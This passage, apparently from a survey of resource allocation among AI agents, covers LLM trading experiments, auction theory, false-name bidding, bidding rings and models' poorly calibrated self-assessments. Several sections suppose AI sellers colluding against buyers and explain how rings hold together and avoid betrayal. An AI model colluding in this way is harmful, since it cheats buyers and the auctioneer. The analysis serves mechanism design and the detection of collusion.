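| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 to 5.4 | 24.7% | 28.1% | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Smith's participants | 5 to 7 | 11.8% | 3.5% | at least 0.67 | 1.00 |

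Only the smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, improved steadily. GPT-5.4 did worst, with efficiency between 0.36 and 0.67.

The main problem was that agents would not give up a little profit to secure a trade. They usually improved on the standing offer by one cent, the smallest amount that would put them in front. If the bid is $1.50 and the ask is $2.50, closing the gap one cent at a time takes 100 improvements, a third of all the turns in a round. Gemini's agents were willing to accept the other side's price when the gap was about $0.50 on average. GPT-5.4's agents mostly waited until the gap had almost disappeared, and the round often ended first.

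GPT-5.4-mini did better largely because of its buyers. Nearly 40% of their improvements to the standing bid were larger than $0.25, while over 90% of its sellers' improvements were a single cent. The cards were symmetrical, so this difference came from how the model behaved in each role. The buyers' larger concessions may also explain why the average price was still $2.13 in the last round.

Missing trades probably explain only part of the loss. In the third round, GPT-5.4's agents made three trades on average and achieved 56% of the possible gain. Three trades between the buyers willing to pay the most and the sellers willing to accept the least would have achieved 80%. The sixth trade adds no gain in this market because it pairs a $2.00 buyer with a $2.00 seller, so a market with only five trades can be fully efficient.

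Gemini was the only model whose reasoning the researchers could read. Its agents wrote more about strategy and maximising profit when they made small improvements, and more about waiting, urgency and securing a deal when they jumped the gap. This suggests that they thought about profit first and completing the trade later, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its choice.

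The comparison with people is less direct because the instructions differed. Smith told buyers to be entirely willing to pay the full price on their card rather than go without, and told sellers the equivalent. The language models were instructed to maximise profit, with no guidance on how to weigh it against the risk of not trading. Their instructions mentioned a limit on the number of orders without specifying it. Smith also called for final offers before closing each period, which gave reluctant traders a clear last chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would have held out as long with Smith's instructions or a warning that time was running out.

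Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit on turns might also have allowed more trades, but they argue that a slow market is still less efficient until it reaches equilibrium. The delay matters more for computing slots, which lose value with every hour they stand idle, than for goods that can be stored.

The results cover three models, one set of cards and one set of instructions. The experiment was not designed to isolate the effect of model size, so it does not establish that larger models trade worse. An earlier replication by Jia and Yuan (2024) also found that language models did not reach equilibrium, though it matched offers differently. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that an efficient format does not guarantee efficient trading by AI agents, but weaker evidence of how much efficiency would be lost in practice.

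In these markets, high prices and repeated one-cent price cuts could appear simply because the agents were slow to reach equilibrium. This makes collusion harder to detect, because regulators or researchers might take the same patterns as signs that AI sellers are cooperating against buyers.

### Order books without an exchange

Researchers have proposed removing the exchange since at least 2002, when Ogston and Vassiliadis published *A peer-to-peer agent auction*. In a peer-to-peer system, the participants' machines deal directly with one another instead of through a central server. Each agent could send its offers to all the others and keep its own copy of the order book. But with 22 traders, each offer would require 21 messages, and the copies could record offers in different orders. If A and B both accept D's ask at the same moment, someone still has to decide which of them gets the slot.

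Agents can save messages by sending offers only to a few neighbours, but they lose the publicity that Smith thought important. Suppose D can reach only C, while E can reach A and B. D sells its slot to C for 3, A outbids B for E's slot, and welfare is 14. The welfare loss disappears if C can also reach B and is allowed to resell, because C gains by selling the slot to B for, say, 5, which raises welfare to 17. Sparse networks can therefore work if agents in the middle act as traders, although each resale takes time and the middleman keeps part of the gain.

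*Towards peer-to-peer double auctioning* identifies the two main obstacles as the participants' independence and the lack of a central authority. It proposes a double auction with no auctioneer and reports that the auction converges quickly. Even with fast convergence, trades still need to be enforced, because without an exchange to check, D could promise the same slot to both A and B.

In *Distributed double auction for peer to peer energy trade using blockchains*, Thakur, Hayes and Breslin let any participant act as the auctioneer and use a blockchain to make it follow the rules. This removes the permanent central auctioneer, but a temporary one still runs the auction, and the market now depends on whoever adds transactions to the blockchain.

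It is hard to say how well these designs would work with real participants. In a Delft thesis on peer-to-peer sharing economies, Hellinga (2025) points out that simplified trading models often overlook how agents behave in practice. More realistic studies tend to be too specific to one case for their results to apply to others.

### When one-item deals get stuck

Agents can also reach an allocation with no order book at all, by starting from whatever they already have and making deals that benefit everyone involved. This works well for separate items but can stall when items are worth more together. Suppose agent 1 owns a processor and a dataset, and the agents value them as follows:

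| | Processor only | Dataset only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Welfare starts at 9 and would be 12 if agent 2 had both items. But if agent 1 sells only the processor, it loses 7 and agent 2 gains 3, so no price suits both. The same is true of the dataset. If the agents trade one item at a time and refuse any deal that leaves them worse off, they remain stuck at 9. If agent 1 sells both items together, any price between 9 and 12 benefits both agents.

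Other cases require a swap. In the earlier example, greedy bidding left two agents with a total welfare of 10 when 18 was possible. Each agent can do only one task, so handing over a single task would not raise the total, but exchanging tasks would raise it to 18. *K-Swaps* extends this idea to exchanges of several tasks among several cooperating agents at once. In its experiments, these exchanges significantly reduced the costs of allocations produced by other methods.

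Swaps between pairs may not reach the best allocation. Suppose three agents in a circle each hold one item and can use only one. Each values its own item at 6, the next agent's item at 10 and the remaining item at nothing. If each agent receives the next agent's item, total welfare rises from 18 to 30. If only two of them swap, one gains 4 and the other loses 6, so they will not agree.

### Which deals guarantee the best allocation

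In 1998, the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm showed that agents always reach an efficient allocation if they can make deals of any size and pay one another. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, give a short proof. Let $W(A)$ be the welfare of the current allocation $A$, let $u_i(A)$ be agent $i$'s value for what it has, and let $n$ be the number of agents. If a deal leads to an allocation $A'$ with higher welfare, each agent can pay

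$$p_i = u_i(A') - u_i(A) - \frac{W(A') - W(A)}{n}$$

where a negative payment means that the agent receives money. The payments add up to zero, and every agent ends up better off by an equal share of the gain. In the example of the processor and dataset, agent 2 pays agent 1 10.5, and each gains 1.5. So a deal can benefit everyone exactly when it raises welfare. Each deal therefore moves the agents to a better allocation, and there are only finitely many allocations, so they must eventually stop. They cannot stop short of the best one, because a single deal leading directly to it would still benefit everyone.

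The agents can make their deals in any order without getting stuck, and if they run out of time, they keep the gains they have made. But finding the deals is difficult, because three agents can divide ten items in 59,049 ways, and the only remaining improvement may involve all three agents.

No simpler set of deals offers the same guarantee for all possible values. For every deal that does not split into separate deals among different agents, Endriss and colleagues construct values and a starting allocation from which the agents cannot reach the optimum without that deal. This holds even if an extra item never makes an agent worse off.

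One-item deals are enough if values are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its items. Each item then belongs with the agent that values it most, wherever the other items go. If items affect each other's value only within separate groups of at most $k$, deals of up to $k$ items are enough. For example, if each of five processors is useful only with its own dataset, agents need deals of at most two items.

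Payments also make more trades possible. If C owns a slot it values at 4 and B values it at 7, B can buy it for 5. Without payment, C has no reason to give it up. If agents can't pay each other but accept any deal that harms none of them and helps at least one, they are guaranteed only to reach a Pareto-optimal allocation, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. C keeping the slot is already such an allocation. A team with a shared goal avoids this problem because its members can accept a personal loss when the team gains more.

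These guarantees also assume that agents recognise and accept every deal that would benefit them. Endriss and colleagues note that self-interested agents may understate their interest to get a better price, and so miss the deal.

### A limit on every form of bargaining

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this problem has no complete solution for a single buyer and a single seller. Suppose each knows only its own value for an item. The two values are independent, each can lie anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

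- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.
- The buyer and seller are each playing their best strategy, given the other's.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value.
- Nobody else puts in money.

The theorem covers both central and decentralised mechanisms. Suppose two agents bargain through any procedure, such as an order book or a long exchange of messages, and both use their best strategies. A trusted broker could instead ask them for their values, work out the result those strategies would have produced, and impose it. Neither agent would gain by lying to the broker, because its strategy was already the best available. So if a decentralised procedure met all the conditions, a broker with honest reports could meet them too. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no broker can, so no decentralised procedure can either.

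The obstacle is that getting both sides to report their values honestly can require a subsidy. Suppose B wants to buy C's slot, and each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. As in a VCG auction, B will report honestly if it pays C's reported value, and C will do so if it receives B's. If B's value is 7 and C's is 4, B pays 4 and C receives 7, so someone else has to supply the missing 3. Averaged over all possible values, including those that lead to no trade, an efficient procedure needs a subsidy of at least 1.67, which equals the entire average gain from trade.

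Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure in this example trades only when B's value exceeds C's by at least 2.5. A simple game achieves this: each agent names a price, and they trade at the average if B's price is at least as high as C's. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value $v$ offers $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{5}{6}$ and a seller with value $c$ asks $\tfrac{2}{3}c + 2.5$. With values of 7 and 4, B offers 5.50, C asks 5.17 and they trade at 5.33. If the slot were worth 5 to C, C would ask 5.83 and they would not trade, even though a trade would produce a gain of 2.

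The agents miss about 44% of worthwhile trades in this way, but these are the least valuable ones, so the agents lose only about 16% of the possible gain. It is even simpler to fix the price in advance and let each agent accept or refuse. A fixed price of 5 would achieve three-quarters of the possible gain here. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a well-chosen fixed price loses at most half of the possible gain whenever the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

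The theorem has exceptions where its assumptions fail. For example, if the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 always gives the item to the agent who values it more. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the theorem's assumption that an agent's willingness to pay doesn't depend on how much money it has, and find that efficient trade can then be possible.

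The theorem does not apply to a team that shares a goal, because its members have no reason to misstate their values. It is also consistent with the efficiency of the two-slot VCG auction, where the auctioneer has no private value for the slots, and with the success of Gode and Sunder's programs, which made random offers instead of looking for the most profitable ones.

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many results showing that the unavoidable loss shrinks towards zero as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, because each agent then has less influence on the price. Smith's 22 participants lost at most a few per cent of the possible gain in their last two periods. Private information alone therefore does not explain why GPT-5.4's agents lost a third or more in the same market.

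## How bidders manipulate each kind of mechanism

Bidders misreport their values mainly because they can influence the price, and how much they can influence it depends on the pricing rule and the number of bidders. They can also bid under several names or agree with rivals on what to bid. Pricing rules that encourage truthful bids do not prevent either on their own.

### Bidding below the true value

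In the VCG auction of the two slots, B gains nothing by misreporting its value of 7, because its price depends only on what A and C bid. In a first-price auction, B gains nothing unless it bids below 7. Suppose each agent knows only that the others' values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If all three bid optimally, B bids about 2.87. B would pay the same average price when it wins under VCG, so bidding low gives it no average advantage over VCG.

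First-price bidding does more harm when agents lower their bids by different amounts. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives the example of a bidder who values an item at $100 but bids $70. A more cautious rival who values it at $90 bids $80 and wins, so the item goes to the bidder who values it less.

Double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both bid, fall between these cases. *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) studies one with $m$ buyers and $m$ sellers who each trade a single unit. Everyone makes an offer at the same time, and the auctioneer sets the price at the $(m+1)$-th lowest of the $2m$ offers. Buyers who bid at least this price trade with sellers who asked for less. A seller that trades never sets the price, so it has no reason to misstate its cost,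 but a buyer sometimes does set the price.

Suppose A and B want to buy the slots that D and E own, which are worth 2 to D and 5 to E. With honest offers of 2, 5, 7 and 10, the third lowest, which sets the price, is B's own 7, so B gains nothing from its purchase. If B bid 5.01, the price would fall to 5.01 and B would gain 1.99. But if B bid 4.67, only A and D would trade, and B would miss a purchase worth making. B does not know how much E values its slot, so it has to balance a lower price against the risk of losing the trade.

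Let $v$ be B's value and $b$ its bid, and suppose the other traders are honest. At B's best bid,

$$(v-b)\,g(b) = M(b)$$

Here $g(b)$ is the probability density of the offer that B has to beat, and $M(b)$ is the probability that B's own bid sets the price. The left side is the expected benefit of bidding slightly more, and the right side is the expected cost. If all values come from one distribution $F$ with density $f$, this simplifies to

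$$v-b = \frac{F(b)}{m\,f(b)}$$

For values spread evenly from zero upwards, the best bid is $\frac{m}{m+1}v$, and every buyer bidding this way is an equilibrium. The table shows the result for such values, including the share of the possible gains from trade that each mechanism loses. The best possible mechanism is the one that loses the least without a subsidy. The fixed-price mechanism sets the price in the middle of the range and picks traders at random when one side is too large.

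| Traders on each side | Bid by a buyer with value 7 | Loss, double auction | Loss, best possible mechanism | Loss, fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.67 | 7.42% | 5.63% | 21.87% |
| 4 | 5.60 | 1.75% | 1.53% | 18.26% |
| 6 | 6.00 | 0.75% | 0.69% | 16.11% |
| 12 | 6.46 | 0.18% | 0.17% | 12.62% |

Traders have no reason to lie under a fixed price mechanism, but with 12 traders on each side it loses about 70 times as much as the double auction. The fixed price mechanism chooses traders at random, so it can exclude the buyer who values the item most.

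In *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994) study a double auction in which $m$ buyers and $m$ sellers misreport to influence the price. They prove that, in any equilibrium, misreporting shrinks at least as fast as $1/m$ and the lost gains from trade shrink at least as fast as $1/m^2$. The loss shrinks faster because a small lie prevents only trades that would have brought a small gain, and few trades have gains that small. In the table, going from 6 to 12 traders on each side cuts the loss to about a quarter. In a working paper with the same title, Rustichini (1992) shows that the loss shrinks more slowly under two alternatives, at a rate of $1/m$ for a dual-price mechanism and $1/\sqrt{m}$ for a fixed price.

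These models assume that each trader deals in one unit and knows its own value, which is independent of the others'. They also assume that traders know the distributions and are in equilibrium. Markets for AI agents could break several of these assumptions. A company that owns half of the servers still strongly influences the price, however many small buyers join. Agents that rely on the same forecast may have similar values. A market with thousands of agents may also consist of many tiny ones, if each agent needs a particular processor in a particular place within the next minute.

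### Bidding under several names

A false-name bid is a bid that an agent places under an invented identity. *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (Yokoo, 2010) shows how bidders can manipulate VCG with such bids. In a version of its example with simpler numbers, agent 1 values each of two items at 6 and both at 12, while agent 2 values the pair at 8 and a single item at nothing. If agent 1 bids under a single name, it wins both items and pays 8, the value agent 2 would otherwise have received from the pair.

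Agent 1 can instead bid 6 for one item as "1a" and 6 for the other as "1b". Without 1a, agent 2 would win the pair, which it values at 8. With 1a present, 1b wins an item it values at 6 and agent 2 gets nothing. 1a therefore pays the difference, 2, and 1b likewise pays 2, so agent 1 gets both items for 4. In Yokoo's original example, one of the items is worth 5 instead of 6, and the payment falls from 8 to 5.

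Agent 1's bids under its two names must together beat agent 2's bid of 8, but under each name it pays only the part of that 8 that its other bid does not cover. If agent 1 bid 8 under each name, each bid would cover the full amount for the other, and it would get both items for free.

Bidding under two names can give the items to the wrong agent as well as reduce the auctioneer's revenue. Suppose agent 1 values each item at 3 and agent 2 values the pair at 8, so agent 2 should get both. If agent 1 bids 6 under each name, it still wins both items for a total of 4 and gains 2, but welfare falls from 8 to 6.

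Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, prove that no payment rule can fully solve the problem. If agents may bid on bundles, no auction can always be efficient and also make honest bidding under one name every agent's best choice. The same numbers illustrate their proof:

1. Suppose two separate agents each want one item and value it at 6, while agent 2 values the pair at 8. An efficient auction gives the items to the two separate agents. Each would still win with a value just above 2, so a truthful auction cannot charge it more than about 2.
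2. A single agent posing as both of them could therefore buy the pair for about 4. To make the pretence pointless, the auction has to charge that agent no more than about 4 when it bids under one name.
3. An agent that values the items at 3 each can then claim to value them at 6 each and get the pair for about 4. It gains 2 by lying, because an honest bid would have lost to agent 2.

Some auctions remove the incentive to use false names but reduce welfare. For example, the auctioneer could sell the two items only as a pair, in an ordinary second-price auction. An extra name would then never lower the price. But two separate agents that each valued one item at 6 would lose to agent 2, and welfare would be 8 instead of 12.

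VCG is safe when extra bidders matter less the more bidders there already are. Let $U(Y)$ be the highest welfare that a group of bidders $Y$ can get from the items. Yokoo and colleagues require that, whenever $Y$ is part of a larger group $Z$, adding any further bidders $W$ satisfies

$$U(Z \cup W) - U(Z) \le U(Y \cup W) - U(Y)$$

The example with the pair breaks this condition. Adding 1b leaves the best total at 8 when only agent 2 is present, but raises it from 8 to 12 when 1a is present too.

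Auctions of identical units meet the condition if each extra unit is worth no more to an agent than the one before. If A wants both computing slots and values them at 10 and 8, it pays 11 under one name. If it uses two names, each displaces only B, so A pays 7 for each slot, or 14 in total, which is 3 more than under one name. The condition often fails in auctions for bundles, because agents usually bid on bundles when items are worth more together.

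The damage to welfare may still be limited. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014) show in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions* that VCG always achieves at least a constant fraction of the best welfare if there is a limit on how much more goods are worth together than separately. They conclude that an auctioneer that cares about efficiency should prefer VCG to mechanisms that rule out false names. An auctioneer that depends on the payments might disagree, since agent 1's false name halved its revenue.

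An agent can also abandon a name after the auction to avoid paying. In another example by Conitzer and Yokoo, one bidder offers $100 for items X and Y together, and another offers $40 for X alone. A third values Y at $20 and would lose with an honest bid. It instead bids $100 for X under one name and $60 for Y under another, and wins both items. It owes $40 under the first name and nothing under the second, so it abandons the first name and keeps Y for free.

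False names are not just a problem for VCG. Iwasaki, Katsuragi and Yokoo, in *False-name bidding in first-price combinatorial auctions with incomplete information*, find that bidders who use them can also do better than naive bidders when winners pay their own bids. The value of a second name varies widely between the mechanisms described so far:

| Mechanism | What an agent gets from a second name |
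|---|---|
| VCG, identical slots with falling values | Nothing; A would pay 14 instead of 11 |
| VCG, bundles | A lower price; agent 1 pays 4 instead of 8 |
| Proportional sharing | Nothing from splitting a payment; the total share stays the same |
| Equal starting credits for every user | Twice the budget |
| Consensus-based auction with one task per agent | A second task |
| Majority vote | A second vote |

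Equal budgets and majority votes are especially vulnerable because each new name adds directly to an agent's power. Voting rules can do little about this, according to Conitzer and Yokoo. For a choice between two options, the best rule that gives no advantage to false names is to follow the vote if it is unanimous and otherwise toss a coin. If 100 agents prefer one option and one prefers the other, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. Arrangements that rely on an honest majority of operators therefore also need a way to stop one operator from joining many times.

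### The price of checking identities

Software agents can create and use false names more easily than people can, though people can also open several email accounts. A program can register thousands of names and run a copy of itself under each one, with different bids and response times. Some common defences are also unsuitable for agents. A CAPTCHA, a test designed to keep programs out, would exclude honest agents too, and limits on how many names can share an internet address work poorly when many users have the same address. Conitzer and Yokoo also point out that keeping the number of false names small is not enough, because an agent may need only one or two.

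The most direct solution is a registry that links every agent to a verified person or company, since one owner might run many agents. But bidders lose their anonymity, and those without accepted documents cannot take part. The registry also becomes a single point of failure, and its operator can change prices by turning agents away, just as an auctioneer can by excluding C. Laws and Nita-Rotaru add that agents from many organisations may have no single party they all trust to do the checking.

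A registry could check fewer agents by looking at the bids first and then verifying only whether certain groups of them came from different agents, as Conitzer proposes in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*. In the example with the pair, the registry would mainly need to check whether 1a and 1b belong to the same owner. This preserves more privacy, but someone still needs the power to demand proof and throw out bids.

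Deposits do not require anyone to know who the bidders are. They work well against abandoned names but do little against a false name that pays its bills and gets the deposit back. The bidder that refused to pay $40 for X, for example, would forfeit its deposit. But at 5% annual interest, locking up 100 credits for a day costs about 0.014 credits, far less than the 4 that agent 1 saves by using a false name. A non-refundable fee above 4 per name would deter agent 1, but it would also drive B out of the two-slot auction, where B gains only 3.

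PANDA, the agent system by Laws and Nita-Rotaru, instead uses a web of trust, in which existing members vouch for new ones. A newcomer proves its identity to a member through an outside channel, such as an existing real-world connection. The member then signs a certificate that links the newcomer's name to its cryptographic key and lists its abilities. Each agent trusts everyone it can reach through a limited number of certificates, starting either from itself or from a "genesis" agent, one of the network's founders.

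In a simulation with 1,000 agents, including five founders ("genesis agents"), each newcomer needed two certificates. Agents that followed chains of up to three certificates from a founder trusted nearly 70% of the others, while those that started from themselves trusted about 10%. Starting from a founder therefore gives an agent many more trading partners, but makes everyone depend on the five founders. An agent that starts from itself avoids this dependence but has a much smaller market, where bidders gain more by misreporting. Agents with different lists of trusted bidders might also disagree about which bids count in an auction.

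Laws and Nita-Rotaru report that over 99% of trusted agents were still running, but this figure does not measure whether those agents were honest, and the simulation did not test false names. A web of trust makes the first false names harder to obtain because members must vouch for them. But once two false names are in the network, they can supply the two certificates that a third needs. A newcomer that knows no members may be unable to join.

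### Bidding rings

Identity checks do not prevent collusion between bidders that really are different agents. Suppose A and B each pay C 1 to stay out of the VCG auction for the two slots. The price falls from 4 to zero, so the auctioneer gets nothing and A and B each save 3 after paying C. C has no reason to break the agreement, because to win a slot it would have to outbid B and pay 7 for something worth 4 to it.

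A ring is less stable in a first-price auction. To benefit from C's absence, A and B must lower their bids, perhaps to 0.10 each. C could then secretly bid 0.20, win a slot and gain 3.80. Under VCG, A and B can keep bidding their full values, which protects them from betrayal at no cost.

When agents bid on bundles, agents that would otherwise all lose can profit by colluding. Suppose two agents each want one item and value it at 3, while a rival values the pair at 8. If each bids 8 for its item, they both win and pay nothing, because either bid alone matches the rival's. Welfare falls from 8 to 6. Yokoo describes false-name bidding as a restricted form of collusion, in which an agent colludes with bidders that had no interest of their own in the auction.

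*Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (Rothkopf, 2007) includes conspiracies between buyers and sellers among the practical problems. These can be very costly if a sponsor subsidises the trades. When B buys C's slot under VCG, B pays the value that C reports and C receives the value that B reports. If B honestly reports 7 and C honestly reports 4, the sponsor must pay the difference of 3. If B instead reports 100 and C reports zero, B pays nothing and C receives 100 from the sponsor, which the two can share.

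Rings that do need to guard against betrayal benefit when their members can see every bid. Suppose A and B compete for one slot in a first-price auction, and B has agreed to let A win for 0.10. With sealed bids, B could bid 0.20, take the slot and gain 6.80 before A found out. In a consensus-based auction, B's bid would appear in A's table within a few rounds of messages, and A could raise its own bid before the auction closed, so B would gain nothing from the betrayal.

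In repeated auctions, the time it takes to discover a betrayal limits how large a ring can grow. Suppose $n$ sellers share a profit equally in each auction, and the market continues after each one with probability $\delta$. A seller that breaks the agreement takes the whole profit for $k$ auctions until the others notice, and then the ring collapses and nobody profits. Loyalty pays at least as well as betrayal if

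$$\delta^k \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

With $\delta = 0.95$, a ring of five holds together if its members discover a betrayal within four auctions, and a ring of twenty can hold if they discover it after one. Public order books and blockchain auctions that record every bid make discovery fast. Publishing bids makes it harder for a dishonest auctioneer to invent them, but it can also help bidders collude. When an auction reveals only the price and tells each agent what it won, a ring has less information for detecting betrayals.

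High prices are weak evidence that AI sellers are colluding, because slow convergence can also produce them, as it may have done in Struski and colleagues' markets. It would be stronger evidence if sellers punished a rival's price cut with sharp cuts of their own and later returned to the old price. Prices that are still drifting towards equilibrium suggest that the agents simply need more time.

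### Honest bids that are wrong

A truthful mechanism removes the reason to lie, but it still depends on agents knowing their own values and costs. If C mistakenly believes a slot is worth 8 to it, it takes B's slot and loses 3, just as it would if it had lied.

For AI agents that bid for work, the main unknowns are whether they can do a task and how much computing it will take. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, use a simple model to show why this knowledge matters. A cheap agent costs $c_L$ per attempt and can do a task with probability $p_L$. A better one costs $c_H$ and can do it with probability $p_H$. A finished task is worth $v$. If the agents know in advance which tasks they can do, and their abilities are independent, a market gives each task to the cheapest capable agent and has an expected value of

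$$p_L(v-c_L) + (1-p_L)\,p_H(v-c_H)$$

For example, suppose $v = 10$ and the two agents have costs of 1 and 3 and success rates of 60% and 80%. The market is worth 7.64 per task, while always using either agent alone is worth 5 and paying both to try is worth 5.2. The market does better only because each agent knows which tasks suit it. If the agents knew only their average success rates, the buyer could not learn from their bids which tasks suit them.

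Fradkin and Krishnan tested how well six models could predict their own performance on 93 software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Before any attempt, each model estimated its chance of solving the problem in one try and the number of tokens it would use.

| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Tokens estimated | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
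| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

The models' success rates were within about five percentage points of one another, but their stated chances of success ranged over more than 30. Only the two Claude models predicted their results better than if they had given their overall success rate for every task. All six underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of about 31. The median estimate is 2% of actual use in the paper's main text but 19% in an appendix, and the averages in the table fit 19% better.

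Fradkin and Krishnan then turned the estimates into bids. In each simulated auction, one model bid against a random price limit between $0 and $1, under a rule that made honest bidding best. Failure carried a $2 penalty, so a model with a stated chance $p$ needed a payment for success of at least

$$\frac{\text{token cost} + 2(1-p)}{p}$$

GPT-5.2's average stated chance of success, 63.2%, gives a minimum bid of $1.16 before token costs, which is above every possible limit. Its actual success rate would give about $0.48. Gemini's stated chance gives $0.15. So GPT-5.2 won only 5.4% of its auctions, while Gemini won 84.6%, although their success rates were identical. GPT-5.2 earned about $0.006 per task, but would have earned $0.385 if it had known which tasks it could solve.

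Telling the models about their past results corrected their overall confidence. Their average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to their actual success rate of 79.0%. But their average profit hardly changed, going from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. Their estimates were more accurate on average, but still did not predict well enough which tasks they would fail.

Overconfident bidders can also take work from agents that would do it better. When the six models bid for 50 tasks in a live market, they solved 29 in one run and 23 in another under the same conditions. Fradkin and Krishnan mainly blame Gemini's aggressive bidding for the worse result. The models solved 28 tasks when they saw a summary of their own past performance before bidding, but the two identical runs differed by six tasks, so that improvement could be due to chance. Newer models, which may judge their own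 abilities better, have since replaced all six.

One possible remedy is to weight each bid by how accurate the agent's earlier estimates were. Agents could also state their chance of success for several computing budgets instead of one, so that buyers can decide how much to spend on each task. But someone has to keep the accuracy records, and agents have to trust whoever does. If new names are easy to get, an agent with a poor record can also start again under another name.

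## Experiments that compare central and decentralised allocation

Central auctioneers can crash, fall behind or cheat, and agents without one may reach a worse allocation or none at all. A designer choosing between the two arrangements needs to know how each performs on the same problem. Moyaux and McBurney (2008) reviewed the literature in economics and computer science and found that claims in favour of either one often had only informal or anecdotal support. Experiments give firmer evidence, although few change only the degree of centralisation.

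### Choosing the number of auctioneers

A cooperating team can also combine central and decentralised allocation by dividing its territory into regions and letting one robot in each region run the auctions there. In 2019, Guo, Karlovitz and colleagues simulated such teams in *The Price of Anarchy* to find out how many regions work best when messages get lost.

Their main test had 60 agents representing mobile sensors. The agents already had 30 tasks when 100 more began to arrive, at about 20 a second. Each task took one second and could require several agents with different abilities. Each regional auctioneer auctioned new tasks among the agents in its group. An agent that moved to another region gave up its unfinished tasks so its old auctioneer could reassign them.

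With perfect communication, one auctioneer for the whole team did best, and performance fell as the number of groups rose. A formula that Guo and colleagues use to work out how many agents a region needs helps to explain this. Suppose any agent can do any task, and a group loses a task if all its agents are busy when it arrives. If an average of $a$ tasks arrive in the time it takes to do one, a group of $m$ agents loses this share of them:

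$$\frac{a^m/m!}{\sum_{i=0}^{m} a^i/i!}$$

With $a = 20$, a single group of 20 agents loses about 16% of its tasks. Four separate groups of five, each with $a = 5$, lose about 28%, because one group may be full while another has idle agents.

Regional auctioneers did better when communication was poor, because messages in the simulation were more likely to fail over long distances and a regional auctioneer is closer to its agents. But with too many groups, performance fell again. At the second-worst of six communication levels, three groups worked best on a 100 by 100 grid and seven on a 200 by 200 grid, where messages had farther to travel. Changing the number of agents did not change the best number of groups.

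Five radio jammers raised the best number from about four to five. They also cut the success rate of attempts to send a message from about 80% to 1% or less, yet the agents still supplied just over 30% of the abilities that the tasks required. Two features of the experiment help explain this: agents kept resending a message until it arrived or timed out, and the 30 tasks they had from the start made up 23% of the total.

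The auctioneers also used stand-ins for agents they could not reach. A stand-in is a small program on the auctioneer's machine that stores an agent's last known status and bids on the agent's behalf. Its bid might win a task that the real agent never receives, so the auctioneer multiplies the expected gain by $p$, its estimate of the chance that the assignment will reach the agent. It calculates $p$ from the agent's last 20 pings and gives the newest ones the most weight. If the three newest pings failed and all the earlier ones arrived, $p$ is about 0.5, and a gain of 10 counts as 5. After about two seconds without a ping, the auctioneer excludes the stand-in until it hears from the agent again.

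Stand-ins improved performance by 10 to 20%. They suit a team with a shared goal, but in a market a dishonest auctioneer could use them as an excuse to invent bids.

The simulation tested lost messages and jamming but not an auctioneer crash, so it does not measure the benefit of limiting a crash to one region. It also measured how much work the agents completed, and the rule for choosing winners does not guarantee a good allocation. Even so, it answers a question that Lott and Honary's benchmark of six robot methods leaves open, because none of the six uses a permanent auctioneer.

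### A second route for evidence

Teams of language models exchange instructions and evidence in ordinary text, so a fault can remove part of a message and leave the rest perfectly readable. In October 2026, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested how three team designs cope with such faults:

- In the sequential design, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
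- In the hierarchical design, a supervisor instructs the worker, checks the evidence and makes the decision itself.
- The flat design has the same chain as the sequential one, plus a direct link from the worker to the agent that makes the decision.

The researchers blocked, delayed or altered messages while the teams worked on 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repair and office work. They used three models and repeated each condition three times. In 15,882 runs with a fault, the flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential teams and 3.2% for the hierarchical ones.

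The direct link explains nearly all of this gap, because it carried a second copy of the worker's evidence that the fault on the main route did not affect. When the main copy was lost, the flat teams' success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the other two designs. The difference was less than one point when the fault hit the request to the worker or a tool's result, because the worker had not yet produced any evidence to copy.

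The choice of faults also widened the overall gap, because five of the six types of fault in the main experiment affected the handover of evidence, where the direct link helps. A test with more faults in the earlier messages would have given the flat design a smaller lead.

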